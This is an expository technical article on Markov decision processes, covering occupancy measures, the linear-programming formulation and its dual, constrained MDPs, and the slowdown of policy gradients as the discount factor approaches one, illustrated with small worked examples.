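# Optimising reward over occupancy measures: linear programming for Markov decision processes and its extension to partial observability

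## States, policies, discounting and occupancy measures

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions in a system that responds partly by chance. At each step the decision maker, or agent, sees the state of the system, picks an action and collects a reward. The system then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Richard Bellman, Ronald Howard and others developed the theory in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Operations researchers use it for stock control, machine replacement, routing and queues. It is also the basis for most of reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards.

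Kallenberg (1983), in *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems*, gives the example of a seller who receives one offer a week for a house. If the seller refuses an offer, it is gone, next week's is uncertain, and the house costs another week of upkeep. The state is the current offer, the actions are accepting and refusing, and the reward is the sale price if the seller accepts or minus the upkeep if the seller refuses. A policy is a rule for whether to accept or refuse each possible offer, and the problem is to find the best policy.

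One can search for the best policy directly, or first choose the share of time the agent spends in each state taking each action and then derive the policy from those shares. Every policy determines these shares, and the expected reward is the sum of the rewards weighted by them. If the agent sees the state, choosing the shares is a linear program, meaning that it maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints.

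This idea is almost as old as the model. Manne (1959), in *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, used the joint probabilities of state i and decision j as the unknowns, and the journal version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (1960), illustrated the method with inventory control. Guy de Ghellinck published a similar program in 1960, and d'Epenoux (1963), in *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem*, treated the discounted case. According to Müller, in *Geometry of Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Cyrus Derman's 1970 book was the first to study these probabilities systematically, under the name "state-action frequencies".

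### The model and a two-state example

An MDP here has finite sets of states and actions. The transition probability α(s′|s,a) is the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and r(s,a) is the reward for taking a in s. The starting state is drawn from a distribution μ.

A small running example has two states, s1 and s2, and two actions, a1 and a2. From either state, a1 always leads to s2 and a2 always leads to s1. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it changes state and 0 when it stays in the same state. It starts in each state with probability one half.

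| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | a1 | s2 | 1 |
| s1 | a2 | s1 | 0 |
| s2 | a1 | s2 | 0 |
| s2 | a2 | s1 | 1 |

The table shows that the best behaviour is to play a1 in s1 and a2 in s2, alternating for ever and earning 1 at every step. Because we can see the right answer without a solver, the alternation example is useful for checking methods.

A stationary policy π assigns each action a probability π(a|s) in each state, and these probabilities do not change over time. Müller recounts the classic result that, in an MDP, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal among all policies, including those that depend on the time or the full history. This result fails when the agent only partially observes the state.

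### Discounting and the effective horizon

A process that runs for ever can pile up infinite reward, so the total cannot rank policies. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step reduces the weight of a reward. A reward at step t counts γᵗ times its face value, and the sum is then finite. The expected reward of a policy π is

R(π) = (1−γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],  with t = 0, 1, 2, …

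Most authors omit the factor 1−γ in front of the sum. It does not affect which policy is best. The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1−γ), so multiplying by 1−γ makes them add up to one, and R becomes a weighted average of the rewards at each step. In the alternation example, R therefore always lies between 0 and 1. The raw sum used in other papers is larger by a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99.

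The same number, 1/(1−γ), is the effective horizon, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) considers a setting where a strategy loses the same expected amount in every period, so its expected discounted loss over an infinite future exactly equals its expected undiscounted loss over 1/(1−γ) periods.

The effective horizon is a rough scale for how far ahead the agent looks, not a cut-off. At γ = 0.9 the first three steps have weights 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, and the steps after the tenth still hold 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the total weight.

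### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure η of a policy is the discounted share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair:

η(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Here P is the probability under that policy and the given starting distribution. In the literature, η is also called the state-action frequencies, the visitation distribution or the occupancy. Its entries are non-negative and sum to one, because the probabilities of the state-action pairs at each step sum to one, and so do the weights (1−γ)γᵗ.

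*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) explains the occupancy measure η in terms of observing a process at a random time. The weights (1−γ)γᵗ form a geometric distribution over time steps. If we run a policy and observe the process at a step drawn from this distribution, η(s,a) is the probability that we find the agent in state s taking action a. η is therefore an ordinary probability distribution over state-action pairs that doesn't depend on time.

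Summing η over actions gives the state occupancy ρ(s), the discounted share of time spent in state s.

Occupancy measures matter because the expected reward is linear in them. The derivation takes three moves. Start from R and bring the expectation inside the sum over time, which is legitimate because the rewards are bounded and the weights shrink geometrically:

R = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ E[ r(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Write each expectation as a sum over pairs, with the probability of each pair as its weight:

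R = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Σ₍s,a₎ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s,a).

Now swap the two sums. The reward r(s,a) does not depend on t, so it comes out of the sum over time, and what it leaves behind is exactly η(s,a):

R = Σ₍s,a₎ r(s,a) η(s,a) = ⟨r, η⟩.

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The dynamics of the process affect this expression only through η, and the reward enters only as a fixed list of coefficients.

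### One policy by hand

In the alternation example with γ = 0.9, the agent is in s1 or s2 with probability 0.5 each at step 0. If the policy always plays a1, the agent is in s2 from step 1 onwards, because a1 leads to s2 from either state.

Step 0 has weight 0.1, and all later steps together have weight 0.9. Hence

ρ(s1) = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05
ρ(s2) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95.

The agent always plays a1, so η(s1,a1) = 0.05, η(s2,a1) = 0.95, and the other two entries are zero. Of the two pairs it visits, only (s1,a1) has a nonzero reward, equal to 1, so R = 0.05.

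Calculating this directly gives the same result. This agent can earn a reward only at the first step, and only if it starts in s1, so the result is the probability 0.5 times the weight 0.1, or 0.05.

ρ(s2) is the sum of a term for starting in s2 and a discounted inflow from earlier steps. Writing the same balance for every state gives the flow constraints of the linear program.

### Getting the policy back

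Choosing η would be pointless if one could not turn it into instructions for the agent. Fortunately the step back is a division. Under a stationary policy the probability of being in s and playing a at step t is P(sₜ = s) times π(a|s), and since π(a|s) is the same at every step it factors out of the sum over time. This gives η(s,a) = ρ(s) π(a|s), and so

π(a|s) = η(s,a) / ρ(s).

This ratio is the fraction of the time spent in s that goes to action a, which is the conditional probability of a given s under ρ. It is undefined only where ρ(s) = 0, and the policy can choose any action there because the agent never visits the state. If the starting distribution μ gives every state positive probability, this case never arises, because ρ(s) is at least (1−γ)μ(s). In the alternation example at γ = 0.9, ρ is at least 0.05 in both states under every policy.

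Moving between the two descriptions requires some care because R is not linear in the policy. By symmetry, the policy that always plays a2 also gives R = 0.05. If we average the two policies, the agent tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between a1 and a2. It then changes state half the time and R is 0.5, ten times the value that linearity would give.

Averaging the two occupancy measures instead gives 0.025 on each of the two state-action pairs that change state and 0.475 on each of the two that stay. The reward of this average is 0.05, as linearity requires. Dividing by ρ = (0.5, 0.5) recovers a policy that changes state with probability 0.05.

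This average is also the occupancy measure of an agent that tosses one coin at the start and then plays a1 forever or a2 forever. That agent changes state at most once, while the recovered policy keeps changing state now and then. Their discounted shares of time are still identical, and R depends only on those shares. Kallenberg's *Finite State and Action MDPs* states a general theorem behind this. For any mixture of policies, there is a policy that depends only on the current state and the step number and has the same state-action probabilities at every step.

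### Planning, and the pull towards γ = 1

Planning here means computing a good policy from a known model, given by α, r, μ and γ, whereas in learning the agent must discover the transitions and rewards from experience. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) presents linear programming as a method for a fully specified MDP, and recovers the optimal policy from the optimal distribution over state-action pairs.

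The discount factor γ is part of that description, but often the least natural part. An interest rate or a probability of stopping at each step can determine γ, but often neither applies and the modeller picks a number. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) calls discounting "a kind of mathematical hack" that goes back to Bellman. When γ is chosen for convenience, there are good reasons to want it close to 1.

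Long tasks are one reason to choose a discount factor γ close to 1. A reward that arrives after 100 steps keeps about 37% of its value at γ = 0.99, but less than 0.003% at γ = 0.9. If rewards are sparse, as is often the case when the agent is rewarded only for finishing the task, a small γ gives it almost no incentive to pursue them.

*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that values only reward with one that also values information, using different discount factors γ on tasks where the agent must observe before it can act well. On two tasks that call for several observations, the planners behaved identically at γ = 0.9, stopping after about two observations on one task and about six on the other. At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking planner succeeded more often, by 22 and 7 percentage points. On a third task, with a single observation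 action, both planners succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ. The 0.99 threshold is therefore specific to the first two tasks, though the mechanism is general.

Discounting can also make it optimal never to reach a goal. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step it takes in a loop. Without discounting, looping for ever has a return of −∞, so any finite route to the goal is better. At γ = 0.9 the loop's return is only −10, so the agent prefers it to a route with a discounted return of −11. At γ = 0.99 the loop's return falls to −100. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* illustrates the failure on a line of six positions with the goal at one end, and treats raising γ towards 1 as a hopeful remedy rather than a reliable one.

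Many people care about the long-run average reward per step and use discounting as a stand-in for it. Müller proves that R, when it includes the factor 1−γ, tends to that average as γ approaches 1. David Blackwell had already shown that some policy is optimal for every discount factor above a certain threshold, and Kallenberg notes that such a policy is also optimal for the average reward. The threshold depends on the problem. For example, a reward of 1 at every step for ever is better than a single immediate reward of 5 once γ exceeds 0.8, but if the immediate reward is 500, γ has to exceed 0.998.

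## Writing a planning problem as a linear program

A list of non-negative numbers that sums to one is the occupancy measure of some policy only if it satisfies the flow constraints. These require the time spent in each state to equal the sum of the amounts due to starting there and arriving there. For the policy that always plays a1, the 0.95 spent in s2 is 0.05 from starting there plus 0.9 from arriving. Apart from non-negativity, the flow constraints are the only restriction on η, and they are linear, so planning becomes a linear program.

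### The flow constraint

Take the state occupancy ρ(s) and split off the first step:

ρ(s) = (1−γ) μ(s) + (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ P(sₜ₊₁ = s),  with t = 0, 1, 2, …

The process is in s at step t+1 only if it was in some state s′ at step t, the agent took some action a′, and the transition led to s. So

P(sₜ₊₁ = s) = Σ₍s′,a′₎ α(s|s′,a′) P(sₜ = s′, aₜ = a′).

Substitute this into the first line, move one factor γ to the front and swap the two sums. The sum over time turns into η(s′,a′), and ρ(s) is η summed over actions, which leaves

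Σₐ η(s,a) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σ₍s′,a′₎ α(s|s′,a′) η(s′,a′).

Each state has one such equation. *SPOT* (2025), a paper on decision-tree policies, describes the left side as the flow out of the state and the right side as the flow into it from the starting distribution and predecessor states.

The derivation assumes only that the current state and action determine the distribution of the next state. The policy need not be stationary, so the η of a policy that depends on the time step or the whole history also satisfies these equations.

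### Every feasible η comes from a policy

For the other direction, suppose η is non-negative and satisfies the flow constraint in every state. Let ρ(s) be the sum of η(s,a) over actions, and define π(a|s) = η(s,a)/ρ(s) wherever ρ(s) is positive. In all other states, π can choose any action. We still have to show that an agent following π spends a share ρ(s) of its time in s.

Let p(s|s′) = Σₐ π(a|s′) α(s|s′,a) be the chance of moving from s′ to s under π. The flow constraints then read

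ρ(s) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σ p(s|s′) ρ(s′),  summed over s′.

By the first half of the proof, the true state occupancy of π satisfies the same equations, so we need only show that they have a single solution. Let d be the difference between two solutions. The starting terms cancel, so d(s) = γ Σ p(s|s′) d(s′). Since the probabilities p(s|s′) sum to one over s, taking absolute values and summing over s shows that the sum of |d(s)| is at most γ times itself. Because γ is below 1, this sum is zero and the two solutions are equal. Hence ρ is the state occupancy of π, and multiplying by π(a|s) gives back η.

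*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) proves both directions and extends them to γ = 1 under an extra assumption. The two directions together also imply that memory cannot increase the reward here, because any policy, even one with memory, has an η that satisfies the flow constraints, and some stationary policy has the same η and so the same R.

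### The program

The planning problem is now:

maximise Σ₍s,a₎ r(s,a) η(s,a)

subject to Σₐ η(s,a) − γ Σ₍s′,a′₎ α(s|s′,a′) η(s′,a′) = (1−γ) μ(s) for every state s,

and η(s,a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

A model with 20 states and 4 actions gives 80 unknowns and 20 equations. To hand the problem to a solver, build a matrix with one row per state and one column per state-action pair. The column for (s′,a′) contains a 1 in the row of s′, minus γ times the probability of each next state. For the alternation example at γ = 0.9 the numbers are:

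| | (s1,a1) | (s1,a2) | (s2,a1) | (s2,a2) | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, s1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.05 |
| Flow, s2 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |

The 0.1 entries belong to the state-action pairs that leave the state unchanged, where the 1 and the −0.9 fall in the same row and are added together. Every column of flow coefficients sums to 1−γ, which is 0.1 here. Checking these sums in code usually reveals a transposed transition matrix.

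Summing the equality constraints gives (1−γ) Σ η = 1−γ. When γ < 1, the entries of η therefore sum to one without a separate constraint.

### Vertices are deterministic policies

The constraints define a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. A vertex is a corner of the polytope, a point that is not a mixture of two other points in it. A linear objective always reaches its maximum over a polytope at at least one vertex, and sometimes at other points too.

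*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the vertices of the occupancy polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. To see that each of these measures is a vertex, suppose the occupancy measure η of a deterministic policy were a mixture of two other feasible points y and z. No entry is negative, so y and z must be zero wherever η is zero. The policies that generate y and z therefore play the same action as the deterministic policy in every state they visit. This gives them the same occupancy measure, which contradicts the assumption that y and z differ from η.

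The converse follows from counting positive entries. Kallenberg quotes a standard fact from linear programming theory that a feasible point is a vertex exactly when the columns belonging to its positive entries are linearly independent. With n states there are n rows, so at most n columns can be independent, and a vertex has at most n positive entries. If the agent visits every state, each state needs at least one positive entry, so each has exactly one, and therefore one action. If the agent misses some states, their rows are zero in the relevant columns because no positive entry sends any flow to them, and the same count works for the remaining states.

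In the alternation example there are six ways to pick two of the four entries as the non-zero ones. Two of the six would put all the time into a single state, and they require a negative entry. The other four are the vertices:

| Action in s1 | Action in s2 | η(s1,a1) | η(s1,a2) | η(s2,a1) | η(s2,a2) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | a2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a1 | a1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
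| a2 | a2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| a2 | a1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The alternating policy in the first row is optimal. With only four vertices, we can compare them all. With 20 states and 4 actions, there are about 1.1 trillion vertices if every policy visits every state, so a solver has to find the best one without listing them.

Some vertex is always optimal, so the classic result that a deterministic stationary policy is enough follows from the shape of the feasible set.

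### Changing one state moves η along a straight line

When the policies π₀ and π₁ at two vertices differ in only one state, randomising between their actions in that state traces out the straight line between their occupancy measures. Each point on this line is a mixture of the two measures, with weight c on the second, and satisfies the flow constraints because they are linear. Dividing the mixture by ρ gives the shared policy in every state where π₀ and π₁ agree, and a mixture of their actions in the state where they differ. As c increases from 0 to 1, the weight λ on π₁ in that state also increases continuously from 0 to 1.

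η does not move along the line at a constant speed as the weight λ on π₁ increases. Müller and Montúfar show that the fraction of the distance covered is c = λ ρ_λ/ρ₁, where ρ_λ and ρ₁ are the occupancies of the changed state under the mixed policy and under π₁. For example, suppose we start from always playing a2 and raise the probability of a1 in s1 from 0 to 1, which ends at alternation. When that probability is one half, η has covered about 66% of the distance and R is about 0.67, compared with 0.525 at the midpoint of the line.

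If the two policies differ in several states, the path curves, which is why tossing a fair coin at every step between always-a1 and always-a2 did so much better than averaging their occupancy measures. Müller and Montúfar show that the path is a ratio of polynomials in λ whose degree is at most the number of states where the policies differ.

### The dual program and Bellman's equation

Listing the vertices was a practical way to prove that alternation is optimal because there were only four. In general, proving that a policy is optimal requires an upper bound on the reward that any policy can achieve.

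Attach a number V(s) to every state, for the moment any number at all. The two sides of the flow constraint are equal, so one can add V(s) times their difference to R, for every s, without changing R. Collecting the terms that multiply each η(s,a) gives

R = (1−γ) Σₛ μ(s) V(s) − Σ₍s,a₎ η(s,a) δ(s,a),

where δ(s,a) = V(s) − r(s,a) − γ Σ α(s′|s,a) V(s′), summed over s′.

The quantity δ is the Bellman slack. If V makes every slack non-negative, the second sum only subtracts, and no policy can earn more than (1−γ) Σ μ(s) V(s). The lowest such bound is the solution of another linear program, the dual:

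minimise (1−γ) Σₛ μ(s) V(s)

subject to V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ α(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every s and a.

The dual has one unknown per state and one constraint per state-action pair. Many texts start from this program over values and call it the primal, which makes the program over η the dual. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does so, while *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) starts from η, as here, and obtains the values through Lagrange multipliers on the flow constraints.

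The dual constraints are a loosened form of Bellman's optimality equation. Let V*(s) be the largest expected discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, as a raw sum without the factor 1−γ. Bellman's equation is

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σ α(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ].

Replacing the equality with "at least" and requiring it for each action separately gives the dual's constraint set, as *A Two-Timescale Primal-Dual Framework for Reinforcement Learning via Online Dual Variable Guidance* (2025) explains. Of the many vectors V that satisfy these inequalities, V* is the smallest in every state. This is because the formula for R, applied to a process that starts in s with certainty, gives V(s) as an upper bound on the raw discounted reward of every policy from s, including the best one. Kallenberg calls vectors that satisfy the inequalities "superharmonic" and bases his whole treatment on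 V* being the smallest of them. According to *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual* (2019), V* is therefore the solution of the value program for any positive weights on the states.

The two programs also have the same optimal value. Suppose that in each state the agent picks an action that attains the maximum in Bellman's equation. Under V* the slack is zero at every state-action pair this policy uses, so the sum Σ η δ is zero and R equals the bound. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) gives this argument for problems with a fixed number of steps, and the same argument works with discounting.

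### A certificate of optimality

Given an η and a V, we can verify that η is optimal by checking three conditions: η is non-negative and satisfies the flow constraints, every slack δ is non-negative, and η(s,a) δ(s,a) = 0 for every state-action pair. The last condition, complementary slackness, means that an optimal policy spends time only on pairs with zero slack. We can run these checks without trusting the solver or knowing which algorithm it used.

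For the alternation example, assume that alternation is optimal and require zero slack on the two pairs it uses:

V(s1) = 1 + 0.9 V(s2)
V(s2) = 1 + 0.9 V(s1).

The solution is V(s1) = V(s2) = 10. The two staying pairs have slack 10 − 0 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, so their constraints hold. The bound is 0.1 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10) = 1, so R = 1 is the best any policy can do.

A wrong guess at the optimal policy produces a negative slack. If we assume that always playing a1 is optimal, setting the slack to zero on the state-action pairs that policy uses gives V(s2) = 0 and V(s1) = 1. The slack at (s2,a2) is then 0 − 1 − 0.9 = −1.9. The policy can therefore be improved at this pair, and switching to a2 in s2 gives the optimum.

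The formula for R also shows how much reward a poor policy loses and at which state-action pairs. With V = (10, 10), the policy that always plays a1 spends 0.95 of its time on (s2,a1), which has slack 1, so it falls 0.95 short of the optimum. This matches R = 0.05.

A solver returns rounded numbers, so some slacks may be slightly negative. If every slack is at least −ε, no policy earns more than the bound plus ε, because the entries of η sum to one.

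Each dual value is also a shadow price, the change in the optimum per unit change in its constraint's right-hand side. Raising the right-hand side for s1 from 0.05 to 0.06, so that a little more of the process starts there, increases the optimum by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1.

### Adding a cost limit

Many planning problems have a second quantity to keep in bounds, such as energy use or time spent in a risky state. If action a in state s costs c(s,a), the discounted average cost of a policy is Σ c(s,a) η(s,a). A limit b on it is one more linear inequality:

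Σ₍s,a₎ c(s,a) η(s,a) ≤ b.

The result is a constrained MDP. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) reduces this problem to a linear program over the achievable occupancy measures. Bellman's equation alone does not handle such a limit, because the limit ties together choices made in different states. In 1983, Kallenberg knew of no way to solve such problems except linear programming.

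Suppose η(s1,a1) may be at most 0.3 in the alternation example. Alternation needs 0.5 and is out. The second flow constraint gives η(s2,a2) = 0.05 + 0.9 η(s1,a1) − 0.1 η(s2,a1), and therefore

R = η(s1,a1) + η(s2,a2) = 0.05 + 1.9 η(s1,a1) − 0.1 η(s2,a1).

The optimal solution has η(s1,a1) = 0.3 and η(s2,a1) = 0. Then η(s2,a2) = 0.32, η(s1,a2) = 0.38, and R = 0.62. Dividing η by ρ gives the policy. In s2 the agent always plays a2. In s1 it plays a1 with probability 0.3/0.68 ≈ 0.44 and a2 otherwise.

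Randomising is worth a lot here. The best deterministic policy within the limit earns only 0.05.

The limit on η(s1,a1) adds one variable to the dual, a multiplier λ ≥ 0. The agent uses three state-action pairs, and all three must have zero slack once λ is subtracted from the reward of (s1,a1). This gives V(s1) = 0, V(s2) = 1 and λ = 1.9. The unused pair (s2,a1) has slack 0.1, so this dual solution is feasible. Its objective is 0.1 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) + 0.3 × 1.9 = 0.62, which equals the primal value and so proves the primal solution optimal. Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.31 would add 0.019 to the optimal value.

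At λ = 1.9, both actions in s1 are equally good. Taking a1 gives a penalised reward of −0.9 and then a discounted value of 0.9 in s2, for a total of 0, and staying in s1 for ever is also worth 0. Any mixture of the two actions is therefore optimal, so λ alone does not determine the policy, and the probability 0.44 comes from the limit on the cost. Planners who subtract a penalty for the cost and then run an ordinary MDP solver can miss this, because the solver will return a deterministic policy. Of the two it could return, one breaks the limit and the other earns 0.05.

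### How many states need randomising

Each cost limit adds one row to the program, so a vertex can have at most one more positive entry per limit. With K limits, an optimal vertex has at most K positive entries beyond the one per visited state, so the agent needs to randomise in at most K states. Only binding limits count towards this bound. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves the bound for discounted problems, even with countably many states. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves it for the long-run average in models where every deterministic policy leads to a single recurrent set of states.

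The constrained optimum lies on the edge between always playing a2 and alternation, 60% of the way towards alternation. The agent can therefore also carry out the same solution by choosing at random once, at the start, to alternate for ever with probability 0.6 or play a2 for ever with probability 0.4. The limit holds, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and R is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.62. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves a general version for average costs, in which one random draw among at most K + 1 deterministic policies is enough. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, study when a randomised policy's occupancy measure splits in this way into those of simpler policies, for much more general state and action spaces.

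The two methods have the same η but behave differently. With a single coin toss, 60% of runs follow alternation, which on its own breaks the limit, and 40% never use a1 in s1, so the limit holds only on average across runs. The stationary policy also meets the limit only in expectation, but it spreads the use of a1 within each run. This difference matters when the cost is an injury or a fine and the planner gets only one run.

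*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) analyses a learning method that uses the single coin toss. Before each episode, the method chooses at random between a policy known to stay within the cost limit b and a new policy that may exceed it. If the safe policy costs at most β and the new one at most w, the safe policy gets probability (w − b)/(w − β). With always-a2 as the safe policy and alternation as the new one, this is (0.5 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0) = 0.4, the same weight as above.

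Each additional limit adds a row, and the program stays linear. Milosevic and Scherf point out that the objective and limits need not be linear in η. If the objective is concave and the limits are convex, the problem is still convex over the same polytope.

### States the agent never visits

The first common mistake is to divide by zero. Suppose the alternation process always starts in s1 and a limit forbids (s1,a1). The agent then stays in s1, both entries of η for s2 are zero, and the program does not determine an action in s2, since any action there is optimal for this starting state. But if the agent does end up in s2, because the model was slightly wrong or someone restarts the process there, a2 earns 1 at once and a1 earns nothing for as long as the agent keeps playing it. Code that defaults to the first action in the list would choose a1.

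Rounding makes the problem harder to spot. A solver may return 10⁻¹² where the true value is zero, and the ratio of two such numbers looks like a valid probability. It is safer to treat any ρ(s) near the solver's tolerance as zero.

The usual remedy is to give every state some starting probability. Without cost limits, a policy that is optimal from every state remains optimal whatever the choice of μ. Giving every state some starting probability also ensures that the dual returns V* everywhere. Otherwise, the dual may return a value above V* in a state that has no starting probability and that the optimal policy never reaches, because lowering that value would not improve the dual objective.

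With a cost limit, changing μ can change the optimal policy. If the alternation process always starts in s1, the limit of 0.3 gives an optimum of 0.57 and a probability of about 0.41 for a1 in s1, instead of 0.62 and 0.44. For constrained problems, the planner therefore has to keep the true μ and choose sensible actions for the unvisited states separately.

### Normalisation

The second common mistake is to mix conventions. Ye (2023), in *Open Questions on the Markov Decision/Game Process*, writes the flow constraints with 1 on the right-hand side for every state, so his variables are discounted counts of actions and not shares of time. Others use μ(s) without the factor 1−γ. All these programs have the same optimal policies, but the numbers a solver prints are different. For the alternation example:

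| Form of the flow constraints | Sum of η | Optimum | V(s1), V(s2) | Limit equivalent to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand side (1−γ) μ(s) | 1 | 1 | 10, 10 | 0.3 |
| Right-hand side μ(s) | 10 | 10 | 10, 10 | 3 |
| Right-hand side 1 | 20 | 20 | 10, 10 | 6 |
| Both sides divided by 1−γ | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0.3 |

Changing only the right-hand side rescales η and the optimum but leaves the dual values unchanged. The cost limit must be rescaled too. Writing 0.3 in the second form makes the real limit 0.03, which lowers the optimal share-of-time reward from 0.62 to about 0.11 without an error message.

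Dividing the rows by 1−γ has the opposite effect. It leaves η and R correct but multiplies the dual values by 1−γ. Someone who substitutes V = (1, 1) into the certificate then finds a slack of 1 − 1 − 0.9 = −0.9 at (s1,a1) and wrongly rejects an optimal policy. Rescaling the rewards by 1−γ changes the dual values in the same way. A solver that only minimises needs −r as its objective, and it then returns dual values of −10.

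A subtler mistake is to add a row requiring η to sum to one. With (1−γ) μ(s) on the right-hand side, this row is redundant and makes the dual values non-unique. In the alternation example, the solver may return V = (0, 0) with a multiplier of 1 on the extra row, which is as valid as V = (10, 10) with a multiplier of 0. With μ(s) on the right-hand side, the flow constraints already fix the sum at 10, so the extra row makes the program infeasible.

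## Why policy gradients slow down as the discount factor nears one

Most reinforcement learning methods don't use a linear program. Policy gradient methods optimise the policy directly. They compute how the expected reward R changes when the policy changes slightly, then adjust the policy in the direction that increases R. They suit problems too large to write down as a table, but on small problems, where every quantity can be computed exactly, they can be very slow when γ is close to 1.

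### The policy gradient and the softmax

Let θ be the parameters that determine the policy. A vanilla policy gradient method repeats the update θ ← θ + h ∇R(θ), where h is a small positive step size.

Computing the gradient takes two more quantities. Q(s,a) is the expected raw discounted reward of an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows the policy, and V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the policy's own actions. Their difference A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is the advantage of a. The policy gradient theorem then gives

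∂R/∂θ = Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ Q(s,a) ∂π(a|s)/∂θ.

A change in the policy at state s matters in proportion to the time spent there, ρ(s), and to the value of each action from there on. A planner who knows the model can find V by solving a system of linear equations, one per state, and ρ by solving the flow constraints for the current policy. A learner has to estimate both from experience. The gradients below are exact unless stated otherwise, so estimation noise does not contribute to the slowdown.

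The usual way to turn arbitrary numbers into probabilities is the softmax, with one parameter per state-action pair:

π(a|s) = exp θ(s,a) / Σ exp θ(s,a′), summed over the actions a′.

Any θ gives a valid policy, so the planner never has to push an update back into the allowed range. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, derive the gradient for this case. In terms of R it is

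∂R/∂θ(s,a) = ρ(s) π(a|s) A(s,a).

If the agent rarely visits the state, or rarely takes the action, the parameter hardly moves, however good the action is.

### The leaving example

Take a process with two states. In s1 the agent earns 1 at every step, and its policy leaves with probability p for s2, an absorbing state with reward 0. The process starts in s1. The agent is still there at step t with probability (1−p)ᵗ, so

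R(p) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ(1−p)ᵗ = (1−γ) / (1−γ+γp).

The best policy is p = 0, which gives R = 1. The slope of R with respect to p is −γ(1−γ)/(1−γ+γp)². At p = 0 the slope is −γ/(1−γ), which is −9 at γ = 0.9 and −9,999 at γ = 0.9999. At p = 0.5 and γ = 0.9999, it is only about −0.0004.

The theorem explains both extremes, because the slope is the discounted time spent in s1 multiplied by the value lost by leaving, γV(s1). At γ = 0.9999, an agent that never leaves spends all its time in s1 and would lose nearly 10,000 by leaving. An agent with p = 0.5 spends 0.02% of its discounted time in s1 and loses about 2 by leaving, because it would soon have left anyway.

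The table gives the number of steps gradient ascent takes to move p from 0.5 to 0, with p set to zero if a step overshoots. The step size is either h = 0.01 or the standard cautious choice, one divided by the largest curvature of R. That curvature is 2γ²/(1−γ)² here.

| γ | Slope at p = 0 | Slope at p = 0.5 | Steps with h = 0.01 | Steps with the cautious h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −9 | −0.30 | 70 | 110 |
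| 0.99 | −99 | −0.039 | 440 | 86,000 |
| 0.999 | −999 | −0.0040 | 4,200 | 84 million |
| 0.9999 | −9,999 | −0.00040 | 41,700 | 83 billion |

In this example the cautious step is smaller than it needs to be, because a step that is too long just lands on the optimum. But cost limits, entropy bonuses and partial observations can put the best value of p strictly between 0 and 1. Near such an optimum, a gradient step of size h multiplies the remaining error by 1 − hc, where c is the curvature, so the iterates oscillate and move further from the optimum once h exceeds 2/c. With a curvature near 2 × 10⁸, h has to stay below about 10⁻⁸. At p = 0.5, that step size would move p by about 4 × 10⁻¹².

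Rescaling the reward does not help. At γ = 0.9999, the slope at p = 0 is 25 million times the slope at p = 0.5, and multiplying R by a constant does not change that ratio. The problem is ill-conditioned, so no single step size works well across the whole range of p.

The softmax removes the steep part of R but not the flat part. With two actions, only the difference between their parameters matters, so let θ be the log-odds of leaving, log(p/(1−p)). The slope of R in θ is never steeper than γ/4, which is about 0.23 at γ = 0.9 and 0.25 at γ = 0.9999. At p = 0.5 and γ = 0.9999, however, the slope is only about 0.0001. With step size h = 1, gradient ascent from p = 0.5 takes about 15 steps to reach R = 0.5 at γ = 0.9, and about 10,000 at γ = 0.9999.

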